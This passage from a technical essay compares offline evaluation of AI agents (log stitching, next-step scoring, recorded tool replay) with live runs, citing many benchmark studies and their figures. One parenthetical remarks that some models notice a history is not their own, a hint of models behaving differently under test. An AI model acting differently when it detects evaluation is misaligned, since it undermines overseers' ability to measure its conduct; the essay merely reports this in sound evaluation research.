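Gonuguntla ran six sweeps of 30 tasks each, three switching from the small model to the large one and three from the large model to the small one. In each direction, one sweep used tasks of all difficulties, one used tasks with an estimated fix time under 15 minutes, and one used easy tasks with a reminder of the step limit in the prompt. The starting model first worked on each task to the end. Gonuguntla then forked the run at 30% and 70% of its length and continued from each fork once with the other model and once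 with the original model as a control. After exclusions, 358 switched branches and 359 control branches remained.

Two measures describe how far a branch departed from the original run. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of commands into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The valid share is the fraction of the original run's remaining actions that came before the first mismatch.

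| Switch | Fork | Edit distance, control | Edit distance, switched | Valid share, control | Valid share, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 86% | 39% |

The switched branches diverged more than their controls for both upward and downward switches, at both forks and in all six sweeps. Compared task by task, their edit distance was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.25 to 0.66, and the confidence intervals excluded zero even after correction for four comparisons. After an early switch, the new model's first command differed from the recorded one in 74% of upward and 77% of downward branches, compared with 35% and 6% of controls, respectively.

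These figures are also a check on the assumption that p is constant. If agreement stayed at its first-step rate of about a quarter, a branch would match the log for about 0.3 actions on average before diverging. The actual averages were 0.6 for early upgrades and 2.1 for the early downgrades that diverged. One likely reason is that branches that agree on the first command come disproportionately from tasks with an obvious next move.

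Switching models later in the run preserved more of the log. By the 70% mark, the starting model had already done much of the work, and the new model continued from the edited files.

The switch changed whether the agent solved the task in five branches across three tasks. On the first task, which the small model never solved, the agent succeeded after an early upgrade but failed after a late upgrade of the same run. On the second, it succeeded after an upgrade at either fork. On the third, which the large model had solved, the agent failed after switching down at either fork, while both controls still succeeded. None of the 359 control branches changed the outcome.

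If switching had no effect, five such changes would all occur in switched branches by chance about 3% of the time. But branches of the same task are not independent, and treating each of the three tasks as one observation raises that chance to one in eight. Zhang also cautions about such pairs in general, because a single run gives an unbiased but very imprecise estimate of how often a configuration succeeds. The evidence from outcome changes is therefore only suggestive, and much weaker than the evidence on actions.

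### Noise at temperature zero

Even at temperature 0, the small model's controls diverged from their own originals in 96% of early forks and 90% of late ones. About half of the large model's controls never diverged at all. The two models used different compressed number formats, FP8 for the small one and AWQ for the large one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the model. Either way, a setting of zero did not guarantee repeatable runs. (Batching and low-precision arithmetic on the server are known suspects.)

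Because of this noise, the 3% in the table should be compared with 27%, the share of remaining steps for which the small model followed its own log after an early fork. The switch itself accounts for the drop from 27% to 3%. In the other direction, where the controls were steadier, the drop was from 74% to 8%.

Divergence caused by chance is also less of a problem than divergence caused by switching models. If a shop runs the same agent twice on the lamp complaint and gets two different conversations, both are fair samples of that agent's behaviour. The shop can't predict from a log how one particular rerun will go, but the average reward over many old runs still estimates the average over new ones. Switching the model changes how likely each conversation is, so even an average over many old runs can be wrong for the new model.

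### Predicting switched runs from the logs

Gonuguntla also tested log stitching directly, using the receiving model's logged result on each task as the prediction. The predictions matched the live outcomes in 97% to 100% of branches, depending on the direction and the fork.

This agreement means almost nothing, because only three of the 356 branches in this test succeeded. A rule that always predicts failure would have been right 353 times (99.2%), compared with 351 times (98.6%) for stitching.

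The informative cases are the five in which stitching predicted success or the live run succeeded. Stitching got all five wrong. It predicted failure for the three switched runs that succeeded and success for two that failed. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five, so predictions based on the logs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information.

With only five cases, however, bad luck is hard to rule out. If a switched run has a one-in-three chance of solving a task, even a second live run of the same switch will, on average, fail to repeat two out of three successes. Gonuguntla claims only the direction of the result.

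On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted patch (the code change an agent submitted) had an average similarity of 0.00 to 0.11 with the one the switched run produced. When Gonuguntla used a model's own log to predict its control branch, the average similarity was only 0.31 for the small model and 0.53 for the large one. These averages leave out pairs in which neither run submitted a patch. Counting those pairs as identical, as a naive comparison does, would have made the predictions look much better.

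### Which conclusions survive the objections

The most serious objection is that the agents could hardly do the tasks. The starting models solved at most one of the 30 tasks in each sweep. In the upward and downward sweeps at full difficulty, the large model used up its 50 steps without submitting anything in 24 of 30 starting runs, and the small one did so in 17. Gonuguntla argues that divergence in actions doesn't depend on competence. That seems right about whether actions diverge but not about how much, because two capable agents may agree on the sensible next command more often than two agents that can't do the task.

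The experiment also covers only one agent program, one family of models and one benchmark. Its direction effects do not separate model size from number format. The edit distance compares exact command strings, so two different commands that list the same folder count as a divergence, though this is also true in the controls.

Gonuguntla wrote the stitching rule for the experiment and does not claim that any published benchmark uses exactly this rule. *RouteJudge* (2026), a platform on which users vote between two models' answers, uses a similar method called "historical replay". A newly submitted router receives the recorded score of whichever model it picks, and the record doesn't count if it picks neither. This method looks up a completed comparison, which is sound for single questions. Gonuguntla claims more broadly that anyone who predicts a mid-run switch from logs must assume that a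 model's logged performance carries over to its new position. The stitching rule is the crudest form of that assumption. Where the data allow, an evaluator could correct for the changed history, for instance by importance weighting.

Finally, the experiment never shows that replay ranks a worse router above a better one.

Two findings still hold for these agents. Switching the model early in a run left almost none of the old log valid, an effect well above chance, and switching later left more of it valid. The study does not establish how often replay gives the wrong reward for agents that can do their work.

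### The same rule applied to stronger models

Later experiments that switched models mid-run can be used to check the stitching rule on capable agents, although none was designed to test replay. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. They set seven switch points. The earliest was the step by which 5% of the starting model's solo runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended, and the latest was the step by which half had. The receiving model got the edited files and the full message history. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) restored recorded runs on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, and continued them with another model. The table compares the success rate of these live switched runs with each model's success rate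 alone. The figures from *The Handoff Tax* are averages over the seven switch points and cover only the tasks on which a switch took place.

| Switch | Study | Starting model alone | Receiving model alone | Live switched run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | Ganz and colleagues | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Opus to Haiku | Ganz and colleagues | 75.8% | 54.6% | 65.6% |
| Luna to Sol | Ganz and colleagues | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% |
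| Sol to Luna | Ganz and colleagues | 85.8% | 63.6% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B to Kimi K3, at 30% | Li and colleagues | 29.2% | 73.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B to Kimi K3, at 75% | Li and colleagues | 29.2% | 73.5% | 37.2% |
| Kimi K3 to Qwen3.8-27B, at 30% | Li and colleagues | 73.5% | 29.2% | 69.9% |
| Kimi K3 to Qwen3.8-27B, at 75% | Li and colleagues | 73.5% | 29.2% | 76.1% |

Stitching predicts that a switched run will score what the receiving model scores alone. In Ganz and colleagues' data, the prediction is off by 10 to 17 percentage points, too high for upgrades and too low for downgrades. In Li and colleagues' data, it is off by 26 to 47 points.

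The errors are large enough to reverse a ranking. The stitching rule predicts that switching up from Luna to Sol will beat switching down from Sol to Luna by 20 points, but in the live runs switching down won by 13.5 points. The two directions involve slightly different sets of tasks, but the solo scores on those sets differ by no more than five points. For Kimi and Qwen, the order reverses at both switch points. These are fixed switching rules, not trained routers, so the comparison only partly fills the gap that Gonuguntla left. Neither study ran same-model control branches, and Ganz and colleagues ran each task once per configuration, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

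The starting model's score would have been a closer prediction in all eight rows, but far too low for another of Li and colleagues' pairs. When runs switched from Qwen to GPT-5.6 Sol at 30%, they solved 73.5% of tasks, while Qwen alone solved 29.2% and Sol alone 68.1%. We can't tell from the solo logs which of the two rules to trust for a new pair of models.

This is partly due to what the receiving model inherits. When Ganz and colleagues kept the edited files but removed the earlier model's messages, the success rate for upgrades from Luna to Sol rose from 67.5% to 79.7%, while the rate for downgrades from Sol to Luna fell from 81.0% to 75.4%. Luna's messages had therefore hurt Sol, and Sol's had helped Luna. The form of the handover also mattered. When Li and colleagues put the history in a file that the new model could search, Qwen-to-Kimi runs that switched at 30% rose from 47.8% to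 62.0%, and Kimi-to-Qwen runs fell from 69.9% to 56.6%. That put Qwen-to-Kimi runs back ahead, as stitching predicts. A log of the receiving model working alone contains neither the inherited files nor the inherited messages.

Costs are no easier to predict. The live runs that switched from Haiku to Opus with the full history cost $1.61 per task, more than the $1.12 combined cost of running Haiku alone ($0.40) and Opus alone ($0.72). Each Opus call was more expensive because Opus started with a long history.

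The size of the error depends on the kind of task. Ganz and colleagues also tried 200 BrowseComp questions, which require gathering evidence from the web. On these questions, upgrading from Luna to Sol recovered 96% of the gap between the two models' solo scores, so the stitching rule would have been nearly right. For downgrades, the rule implies 0% recovery, but the live figure was 57%.

Errors on individual tasks can cancel out in an average. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) reports task-level results for a 9-billion-parameter model handing over to a 27-billion-parameter one in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. On 75 tasks, the small model had failed alone and the large one had succeeded alone. The large model solved 52 of these when it took over at a point that a third model recommended. On another 65 tasks, both models had failed alone, but the large model solved 12 when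 it took over at action 16. Stitching would have predicted 75 and 0 successes, so it would have been wrong on 35 of the 140 tasks.

Some of those errors would occur without any switch. Lei and Huang ran the large model alone three times on 100 training tasks, with some randomness in its choices, and the results disagreed on 26 tasks. When three pass-or-fail results disagree, two of the three pairs differ, so two solo runs would give different results on about 17 tasks in 100. The comparison is rough because the tasks and settings differed, but it suggests luck accounts for a substantial part of the 25% error rate.

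### Two routers with both kinds of score

Yang and colleagues scored a rule-based router, UncommonRoute, on both tracks of their benchmark. On the static track, a run fails if the router chooses too weak a class of model for at least one step, and UncommonRoute failed 39 of the 40 recorded SWE-bench runs this way. In live runs, it solved 73 of 100 tasks, compared with 74 for Claude Opus 4.6 working alone.

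The two tracks used different tasks, and the live ones came from only two software projects, so the choice of tasks may explain part of the contrast. But the static rule is also pessimistic by design, because it assumes that one underpowered step ruins the run, whereas a live agent can see an error message and try again. The static cost scores were a useful warning. UncommonRoute had by far the worst cost score of the three routers on the recorded SWE-bench runs, and in the live test it cost $173, compared with $55 for Opus alone.

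Replay came much closer to live results for Wayfinder, a router that directs an agent to the document collection most likely to hold an answer. In *Wayfinder*, Romero and Karypis (2026) first trained the router on the documents that the agent cited in recorded runs, then on those it cited after following the router's advice. They scored the router's choices with F1, which penalises both missed and unnecessary collections. On three test sets, the live scores were 47.7, 64.7 and 86.6, against 50.7, 67.9 and 83.4 with the recordings.

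The loop is weak here because the questions and the correct collections are fixed in advance, each question starts a new run, and one routing choice affects later ones only through the router's memory of cited documents. On two of the test sets, the F1 scores for routing and for the agent's own citations both changed by about three points between the recordings and the live runs. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to check, the citation score fell from 59.7 with the recordings to 50.9 live, while the routing score fell by only 3.2 points.

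## Scoring single steps on recorded histories

Next-step scoring avoids divergence altogether, because the evaluator discards the model's action after comparing it with the recorded one, then moves on to the next step of the recording. Over N steps, the step score is

s = (number of steps where the model's action matches the recorded one) / N.

Suppose the recording of the lamp refund has four actions: the order lookup, the policy lookup, the payment and the closing message. One model looks up the wrong order but matches the other three actions, so s is 0.75. The mistake affects only one step's score because the next history still contains the correct order, 4417, and its price. In a live run, the model would have continued with another customer's order and perhaps refunded the wrong amount. Another model asks for a photo where the recording has the payment. It also scores 0.75, although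 in a live run the customer would have sent the photo and received the 40 dollars.

The score is too generous to the model with the wrong order and too harsh on the model that asked for a photo. A step score can therefore lie above or below the live success rate, and the score itself gives no hint which. (Some models also notice that a history is not their own, which matters more for tests of conduct.)

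### Mistakes that build up

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's actions, studied the kind of error that makes scores too generous long before language-model agents existed. The demonstrations contain only situations the expert got into. A mistake puts the program in a situation it never saw in training, which makes another mistake more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

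Suppose a program errs on 2% of steps while on the expert's path, and on every step after leaving it. In a 20-step task, it makes an average of 0.4 mistakes when tested on the expert's histories, but 3.7 when it runs alone. In a 40-step task, the averages are 0.8 and 12.8. *SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training phone agents, describes the same weakness in agents that learn from demonstrations, which have no way to recover when a screen differs slightly from those in training.

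Developers of self-driving cars use a similar shortcut, the open-loop test. The model receives images recorded while a person drove, and the evaluator measures how far its steering differs from the person's. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently. A model that always steers slightly too far left can have the same average error as one that wavers to both sides, but only the first drifts out of its lane. Codevilla and colleagues also found that offline scores correlated much more closely with driving quality when they used better validation data and error measures. How well offline scores predict driving quality is still an open question for newer models, and *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes another measure intended to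 improve the match.

### Better turns, unfinished workflows

In *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) at Dialpad, a business phone company, scored the same customer-support models on recorded histories and on whole conversations. They started from 130 support workflows, each with a policy, a set of tools and one or more customer goals. Two copies of GPT-5 played the customer and the agent in 1,800 conversations. Two other models checked every conversation, and the 1,027 that both approved went into the dataset.

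Laskar and colleagues made 5,834 next-action examples from the training conversations and used them to fine-tune four models, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Gemma 3. Another 84 conversations, kept for testing, contain 376 text replies and 166 tool calls by the agent. For the test on recorded histories, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the policy, the correct history and the reference action, and used it to judge whether the model's action was acceptable. A separate program checked whether each tool call matched the reference exactly.

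In closed-loop replay, Laskar and colleagues' test on whole conversations, the model's side of the history consisted of its own messages and tool calls. A correct tool call returned the recorded result, while an incorrect one returned an error and the model could try up to two more times. A workflow counted as complete if the model reached the end with no unresolved tool error. Gemini then judged whether the model had met the customer's goal without breaking the policy.

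| Model | Acceptable turns, before and after tuning | Exact tool calls, before and after tuning | Tool workflows completed after tuning | Judged fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 29.2%, 50.7% | 3.6%, 13.9% | 3 of 77 | 0 of 77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.1%, 54.6% | 5.4%, 18.1% | 8 of 77 | 0 of 77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.1%, 41.1% | 3.0%, 0.0% | 0 of 77 | 0 of 77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.5%, 44.5% | 1.8%, 1.8% | 0 of 77 | 0 of 77 |

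Fine-tuning raised the share of acceptable turns by 17 to 22 points for every model. Before tuning, no model completed any of the 77 workflows that needed a tool; afterwards, the best one completed eight. Much of the improvement was in text replies, which make up 69% of the agent's turns. On average, the share of text replies that were acceptable rose from 33.2% to 58.4%, while the share for tool calls rose only from 17.8% to 23.7%. Gemma 3 4B's overall score doubled even though its exact tool calls fell to zero.

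Laskar and colleagues attribute the gap to early errors that spread through the conversation. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that low step scores multiply into a very low completion rate even if the model's own history does no extra harm. The 77 workflows contain about 2.2 tool calls each. If the tuned Qwen3 14B made the right call 18.1% of the time whatever its history, it would complete about 2.5% of such workflows with one attempt per call and about 18% with three independent attempts. It completed 10.4%, which is between the two. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a step score is not a success rate than that errors accumulate.

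Closed-loop replay doesn't measure live success either, because the customer's turns were fixed and tool calls had to match the reference exactly. For the tuned Qwen3 14B, Gemini accepted about 54 of the 166 tool calls on recorded histories, but the exact check accepted only 30. For the tuned Gemma 3 12B, Gemini accepted about 27 and the exact check accepted 3. Gemini may have accepted some wrong calls, but the replay probably returned errors for some sensible ones.

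The final judgement has the same problem. Gemini could accept any valid route to the goal, but was also told that rejected calls had been invalid. Laskar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed customer turns and exact matching may reject valid alternatives. The zeros in the last column therefore show that the models failed a strict replay, and they might have done somewhat better with live customers.

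### When several actions are right

Valid alternatives are especially common on phones, where a user can often reach the same page through a search box, a menu or a shortcut. In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark every acceptable action on 4,173 recorded screens and found an average of 2.95 per screen. If an agent chose evenly among three acceptable actions, a test with one reference action would mark it wrong two times in three. Real agents probably favour the most obvious action, so the test would mark them wrong less often.

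MobiBench keeps one recorded route but accepts any action marked as acceptable at each step. When the agent chooses an acceptable alternative, the test continues from the next recorded screen and writes the recorded action into the history, as if the agent had chosen it. Im and colleagues tested one phone agent, based on GPT-4.1, in four ways on the same tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs agents in working Android apps. The table shows the share of tasks the agent passed, averaged over three runs.

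| Method | All 105 tasks | Simple screens | Moderate screens | Complex screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded route, one correct action | 16.2% | 20.9% | 6.5% | 29.2% |
| Recorded route, several correct actions | 34.0% | 41.9% | 21.7% | 47.9% |
| Live, checked by a program | 30.6% | 44.6% | 23.2% | 14.6% |
| Live, judged by people | 32.3% | 46.5% | 24.4% | 17.4% |

When the recorded test accepted only one correct action per step, it gave half the success rate that human judges found. Accepting alternatives brought the overall figure within two points of theirs, but partly because errors cancelled out. The test slightly underestimated success on simple and moderate screens and greatly overestimated it on complex ones, where it gave a success rate of 47.9%, compared with 17.4% live. This difference is uncertain because only 16 tasks have complex screens. Im and colleagues plausibly suggest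 that it arises because annotators tend to record the shortest route, and the test puts an agent that chooses a longer one back on the short route at the next step.

Im and colleagues report 94.72% agreement with human judges. That figure follows from the two overall averages, 32.3 and 34.0, which differ by about 5%. It doesn't show that the recorded test and the judges passed the same tasks.

Recorded routes also leave out recovery. A live agent that opens the wrong page can press the back button, but a next-step test just marks the wrong tap as an error. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) tested eleven models on 169 tasks, each with both detailed and concise instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9%, but the lowest reported rate of recovery from mistakes. Failed runs typically involved long stretches off the path and repeated actions that made no progress. A next-step test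 can't measure either behaviour because it puts the model back on the recorded path after every step.

### Predicting the live scores of phone agents

A step score can be useful without equalling the live success rate. If models with higher step scores also do better live, a developer can use the step scores to choose between models without running them live. Researchers usually report this relation as R², the share of the variation in live success rates that a linear fit on step scores explains.

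*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this purpose called Semi-Online Performance (SOP). It uses the recorded tasks of AndroidControl, a dataset of phone demonstrations. The usual static test on those tasks gives the model the expert's history at every step, while SOP gives it a history of its own actions and reasoning. The model receives the next recorded screen as long as its action matches the expert's, and the first mismatch ends the task. The SOP score is the average of two numbers: the mean share of each task completed before a mismatch, and the share of tasks completed in full.

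Lu and colleagues report an R² of 0.934 between SOP and success on AndroidWorld, against 0.470 for the static test. They don't state how many models these figures cover. Their tables list SOP, static test and AndroidWorld scores for nine models, five of which are versions of the same base model. Fitting a line to those nine gives an R² of 0.71 for SOP and 0.50 for the static test. SOP is still the better predictor, but the gap in R² shrinks from 0.46 to 0.21.

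It is also unclear why SOP predicts better, because it differs from the static test in more than the history. SOP counts progress through whole tasks instead of single steps. The model works from its own reasoning, but a mismatch ends the task, so its history never contains a wrong action and it never has to continue after one.

Qu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with their semi-online test, which puts the model's own steps into the history only where they matched the reference. The test still scores every step, so it differs from the static test only in the history. They compared both tests with AndroidWorld results for six models.

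| Model | Static step score | Semi-online step score | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

The R² was 0.62 for the semi-online test and 0.48 for the static one. With six models, neither figure is reliable, and the 95% confidence intervals for the correlation both include zero (−0.06 to 0.98 for the semi-online test and −0.27 to 0.96 for the static one). The semi-online test's advantage also depends entirely on the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Without it, R² is 0.65 for the semi-online test and 0.67 for the static one. Qu and colleagues describe their test as an approximation of live evaluation, not a substitute for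 it.

### A ranking is not a success rate

Qu and colleagues also report rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, between each test and the live results. These were 0.77 for the semi-online test and 0.66 for the static one. The two tests' rankings differ by a single swap at the bottom, where the semi-online test correctly puts Qwen2.5-VL-3B last. Both put UI-Venus-Navi-72B first, although two models beat it live. Their lead was about one point, or roughly one of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, so this disagreement may be due to chance.

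Even if step scores ranked models perfectly, they would not give the models' success rates. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and GUI-Owl-7B are nine points apart on the static test and 53 points apart live. To predict a success rate from a step score, a developer has to fit a line to models for which both are known. The line through Qu and colleagues' six semi-online scores predicts a 52% success rate for a new model with an average step score. The 95% prediction interval extends about 43 points either way, which is too wide to show whether the model is ready to use.

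Even agents with similar step scores should differ widely in live success. Success at independent steps multiplies over a task, as agreement with a recording does, so an agent that succeeds at each step with probability s completes a k-step task with probability sᵏ. For a ten-step task, raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the completion rate from 11% to 35%. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports a power law of this general form for agents that operate desktop computers. Its offline test covers 100 tasks and accepts several actions per step, and its scores were clearly correlated with live success when agents had at most 15 steps. The short limit matters because an agent with more steps has more chances to correct mistakes that the offline test counts as final.

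The relation between step scores and live success can disappear across models from different developers. Zhou and colleagues list AndroidControl step scores and AndroidWorld success rates for eight models. UI-TARS-7B matched 78.0% of the recorded steps and completed 33.3% of the live tasks, while GLM-4.5V matched 59.2% and completed 57.0%. The correlation over all eight is −0.04, so choosing among them by step score would have been no better than picking at random. They took the other models' scores from existing evaluations, and differences in how those evaluations were run may have weakened the correlation.

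The relation between offline and live results can be weak with real users too. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) found only a weak positive association between offline accuracy on a coding test and how much of the suggested code users kept in live experiments.

### Saved web pages and live websites

The standard static test for web agents is Mind2Web, which stores pages from real websites and the actions people took on them to complete a task. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) ran three agents on 40 of its tasks, both on the saved pages and on the live websites. On the live sites, agents earned points for milestones that every route to the goal must pass, such as applying a particular filter, so they could take their own route.

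| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Live milestones reached | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 25.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 41.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 35.4% | 10.0% |

MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web, had by far the best static score but reached the fewest live milestones. The reversal in completed tasks means little because the two rates, 7.5% and 10% of 40 tasks, differ by only one task. The milestone scores are better evidence because each task has several milestones. MindAct probably did better on the static test because training on Mind2Web taught it which of several possible actions the annotators preferred, and matching those preferences earns points only on the saved pages.

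More training of this kind can widen the gap. *BrowserForge* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on increasing amounts of web data and tested it on a version of Mind2Web with screenshots and on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. At the 100,000 mark on its data scale, the model's static step score rose from 23.1% to 41.8%, but its live success rose only from 25.7% to 27.3%, a gain of five tasks. With all the data, the static score was 54.4% and live success was 33.3%. More data helped on both tests, but a developer who saw only the static score would have greatly overestimated the improvement on live websites.

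Saved pages also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), who built Online-Mind2Web, checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks in *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% were no longer possible or had an outdated reference route. An agent that has learned how a website works today may lose points for not clicking a button that the site has since removed. Saved pages contain only part of each site, so an agent cannot explore beyond the recorded route.

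Live scores have risen quickly since then. The best of the six agents that Xue and colleagues tested, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the live tasks according to human judges. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a table of published results last updated in April 2026, lists 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 97.0% for an agent from the company Browser Use. The companies reported these scores themselves and used different automatic judges. The best result in independent runs for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 42.3%, with GPT-5, but its maintainers at Princeton have paused adding new models.

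The choice of judge also affects a live score. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the benchmark's own leaderboard, reports that its automatic judge agrees with people on 85.7% of runs. That can be too little agreement to rank two agents. In results from the company Yutori, listed by Steel.dev, human judges put Claude 4.0 ahead of Claude 4.5 by 61.0% to 55.0%, while the automatic judge put Claude 4.5 ahead by 59.3% to 47.7%. A static test could correctly predict only one of these rankings.

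## Recorded tools, users and environments

A model tested with recorded tools and users has to continue from its own earlier steps, including any mistakes, which it does not have to do in a next-step test. It may therefore take a step for which the recordings contain no response.

### How a file answers a call

In the lamp example, the order lookup is a call with a tool name and one argument, the order number 4417. The recorder saves this call and its result in a file. When a new model makes a call during the test, a program combines the tool's name and the arguments into a key and searches the file for it. If the key is there, the program returns the saved result without contacting the shop's database. The program needs another rule for calls whose key is not in the file.

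Looking up saved results by exact match often fails for trivial reasons. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, crawls its tools extensively in advance and saves the results, but some calls still match no saved result because a model writes a city's name slightly differently. Developers therefore often accept approximate matches. In DynamicMCPBench, Kamiński and colleagues compare the arguments field by field, with a general measure of text similarity as a fallback, and return the saved result if the similarity is at least 0.75.

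The fallback measure comes from Python's difflib module. Its standard score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of both texts. The order numbers 4417 and 4418 share three characters, so they score 6/8, or exactly 0.75. Two ten-digit order numbers that differ only in the last digit would score 0.9. If a replay relied on this measure alone, it could return the right order to a model that requested the wrong one, and the run would not show the mistake.

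*CacheRL* (2026), a method for training agents on recorded results, matches calls even more loosely. Half of the agent's calls exactly match a recorded one. For the rest, the program returns the result of a similar call or, if there is none, any saved result from the same tool. This keeps the run going, but an agent that asks about a chair may get a result about a lamp, and *CacheRL* acknowledges that inexact matches add noise.

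In *Firefly* (2026), a language model responds to each tool call. It returns the saved result if the call means the same as a recorded one, writes a new result from the saved ones if the calls differ only in a minor detail such as the file format, and returns an error if the meaning differs. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9% were byte-for-byte identical to real outputs. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls exactly matched the reference calls, while in failed runs 66.8% differed from them substantially. Weak agents may make worse calls, but some runs may also have failed because a reasonable call had no recording, and these percentages can't separate the two causes.

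Matching calls one at a time works only for tools that read data without changing it. Suppose an agent checks the refund status of order 4417, refunds the 40 dollars and checks again. The two status calls are identical but have different correct answers. *TVCACHE* (2026) solves this by matching the whole sequence of calls so far. If the sequence is new, it can run all the calls in a fresh copy of the environment and return the real result. The method works only if the same sequence always leaves the environment in the same state, which hidden state such as a clock can prevent. It also needs an environment that the developer can copy and run, which rules out most third-party services.

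### From a successful run to a test

DynamicMCPBench uses third-party tools from 121 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to software. One language model writes the goals for the recorded runs, an "explorer" agent pursues them, and a "distiller" from another model family turns the successful runs into tasks. Each task combines a request that names no tools with a list of required effects. It may also forbid actions such as deleting a file, and require one effect to precede another.

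One task asks for a comparison of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The explorer fetched basic market data, quarterly earnings, a year of prices, balance sheets and income statements, and the task requires a call for each. A program checks for these calls without using a language model. It doesn't judge whether the final answer is correct, although this task requires the closing message to contain certain words, such as the companies' names.

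Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks and counted a task as solved only if a model passed it on all three attempts. The best model solved 51.2% of the tasks and the worst 7.2%. Thirty-one percent of the tasks were not solved by any model.

Some of those failures were due to faulty tasks. For 104 of the 750 tasks, the explorer's own run did not produce every effect on the list, because the distiller wrote them before Kamiński and colleagues began to enforce that check. The models' overall pass rate was 11.8% on these tasks and 55.2% on the others. Dropping the faulty tasks raised every model's score by about six points and left the ranking unchanged.

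### Why a new route fails

The explorer in the three-company task fetched the prices with "download". The task lists a second tool, "get_price_history", as equally good, and on the live server a model could use either. In the replay, a call to "get_price_history" fails because the file contains only the result from "download". Kamiński and colleagues accept an equivalent tool only if the original run used it.

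Their scores therefore resemble the bottom of the worst-case range, where every departure from the recording counts as a failure. Kamiński and colleagues interpret these scores as lower bounds on what the models can do. They add that their lists of equivalent tools may be incomplete, and that an agent can fail a task by asking a sensible clarifying question.

A check by human annotators supports this reading. They gave 975 verdicts on runs of one model, the strongest that Kamiński and colleagues ran on their own hardware. The annotators confirmed 488 of the program's 514 passes, but they would also have passed 230 of its 461 failures. This would raise the pass rate from 53% to 74%. Live runs might have passed even more often, because the annotators judged replayed runs, and missing recordings may have caused some of those to fail.

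The check covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether the strict scoring lowers all models' scores equally. A model that tends to choose valid but unusual tools would lose more than one whose choices resemble the explorer's. The ranking could then be wrong even if every score is a true lower bound.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Each model received the tools it needed plus eight distractors. When four models were instead given eight tools that a search program picked from the full catalogue of 1,168, their success rates on 150 tasks fell by 16 to 23 points. The recordings come from runs that succeeded, while live servers are sometimes unavailable. A model in everyday use could therefore do worse than its replay score.

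### Live servers a few weeks later

The argument for accepting these limits is that the live servers keep changing. Across 938 completed calls, 33% of recorded effects came back identical, though the rate varied widely with the type of server.

| Type of server | Completed calls | Identical results |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
| AI and agent tools | 115 | 36% |
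| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% |
| All types, including others | 938 | 33% |

Developer tools mostly return versioned files that people rarely rewrite. Government and scholarly sources return ranked search results, which can change when someone adds a document. The date of a live test would therefore matter more for government and scholarly topics than for developer tools.

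Only 0.4% of the completed calls failed because an interface had changed or data had disappeared. Kamiński and colleagues excluded another 320 calls that failed for reasons they could not determine. If all of those failures were permanent, about 26% of calls would be broken.

The overall rate depends heavily on the sample. Law servers account for 46% of the calls, and many of these servers belong to one publisher. Without the law servers, about 38% of results would be identical. The 90% for developer tools is based on only 29 calls. The comparison also counts a search as changed if it returns the same ten documents in a new order, even though an agent could use either list. The measurement therefore doesn't show how much the changes would affect a model's score.

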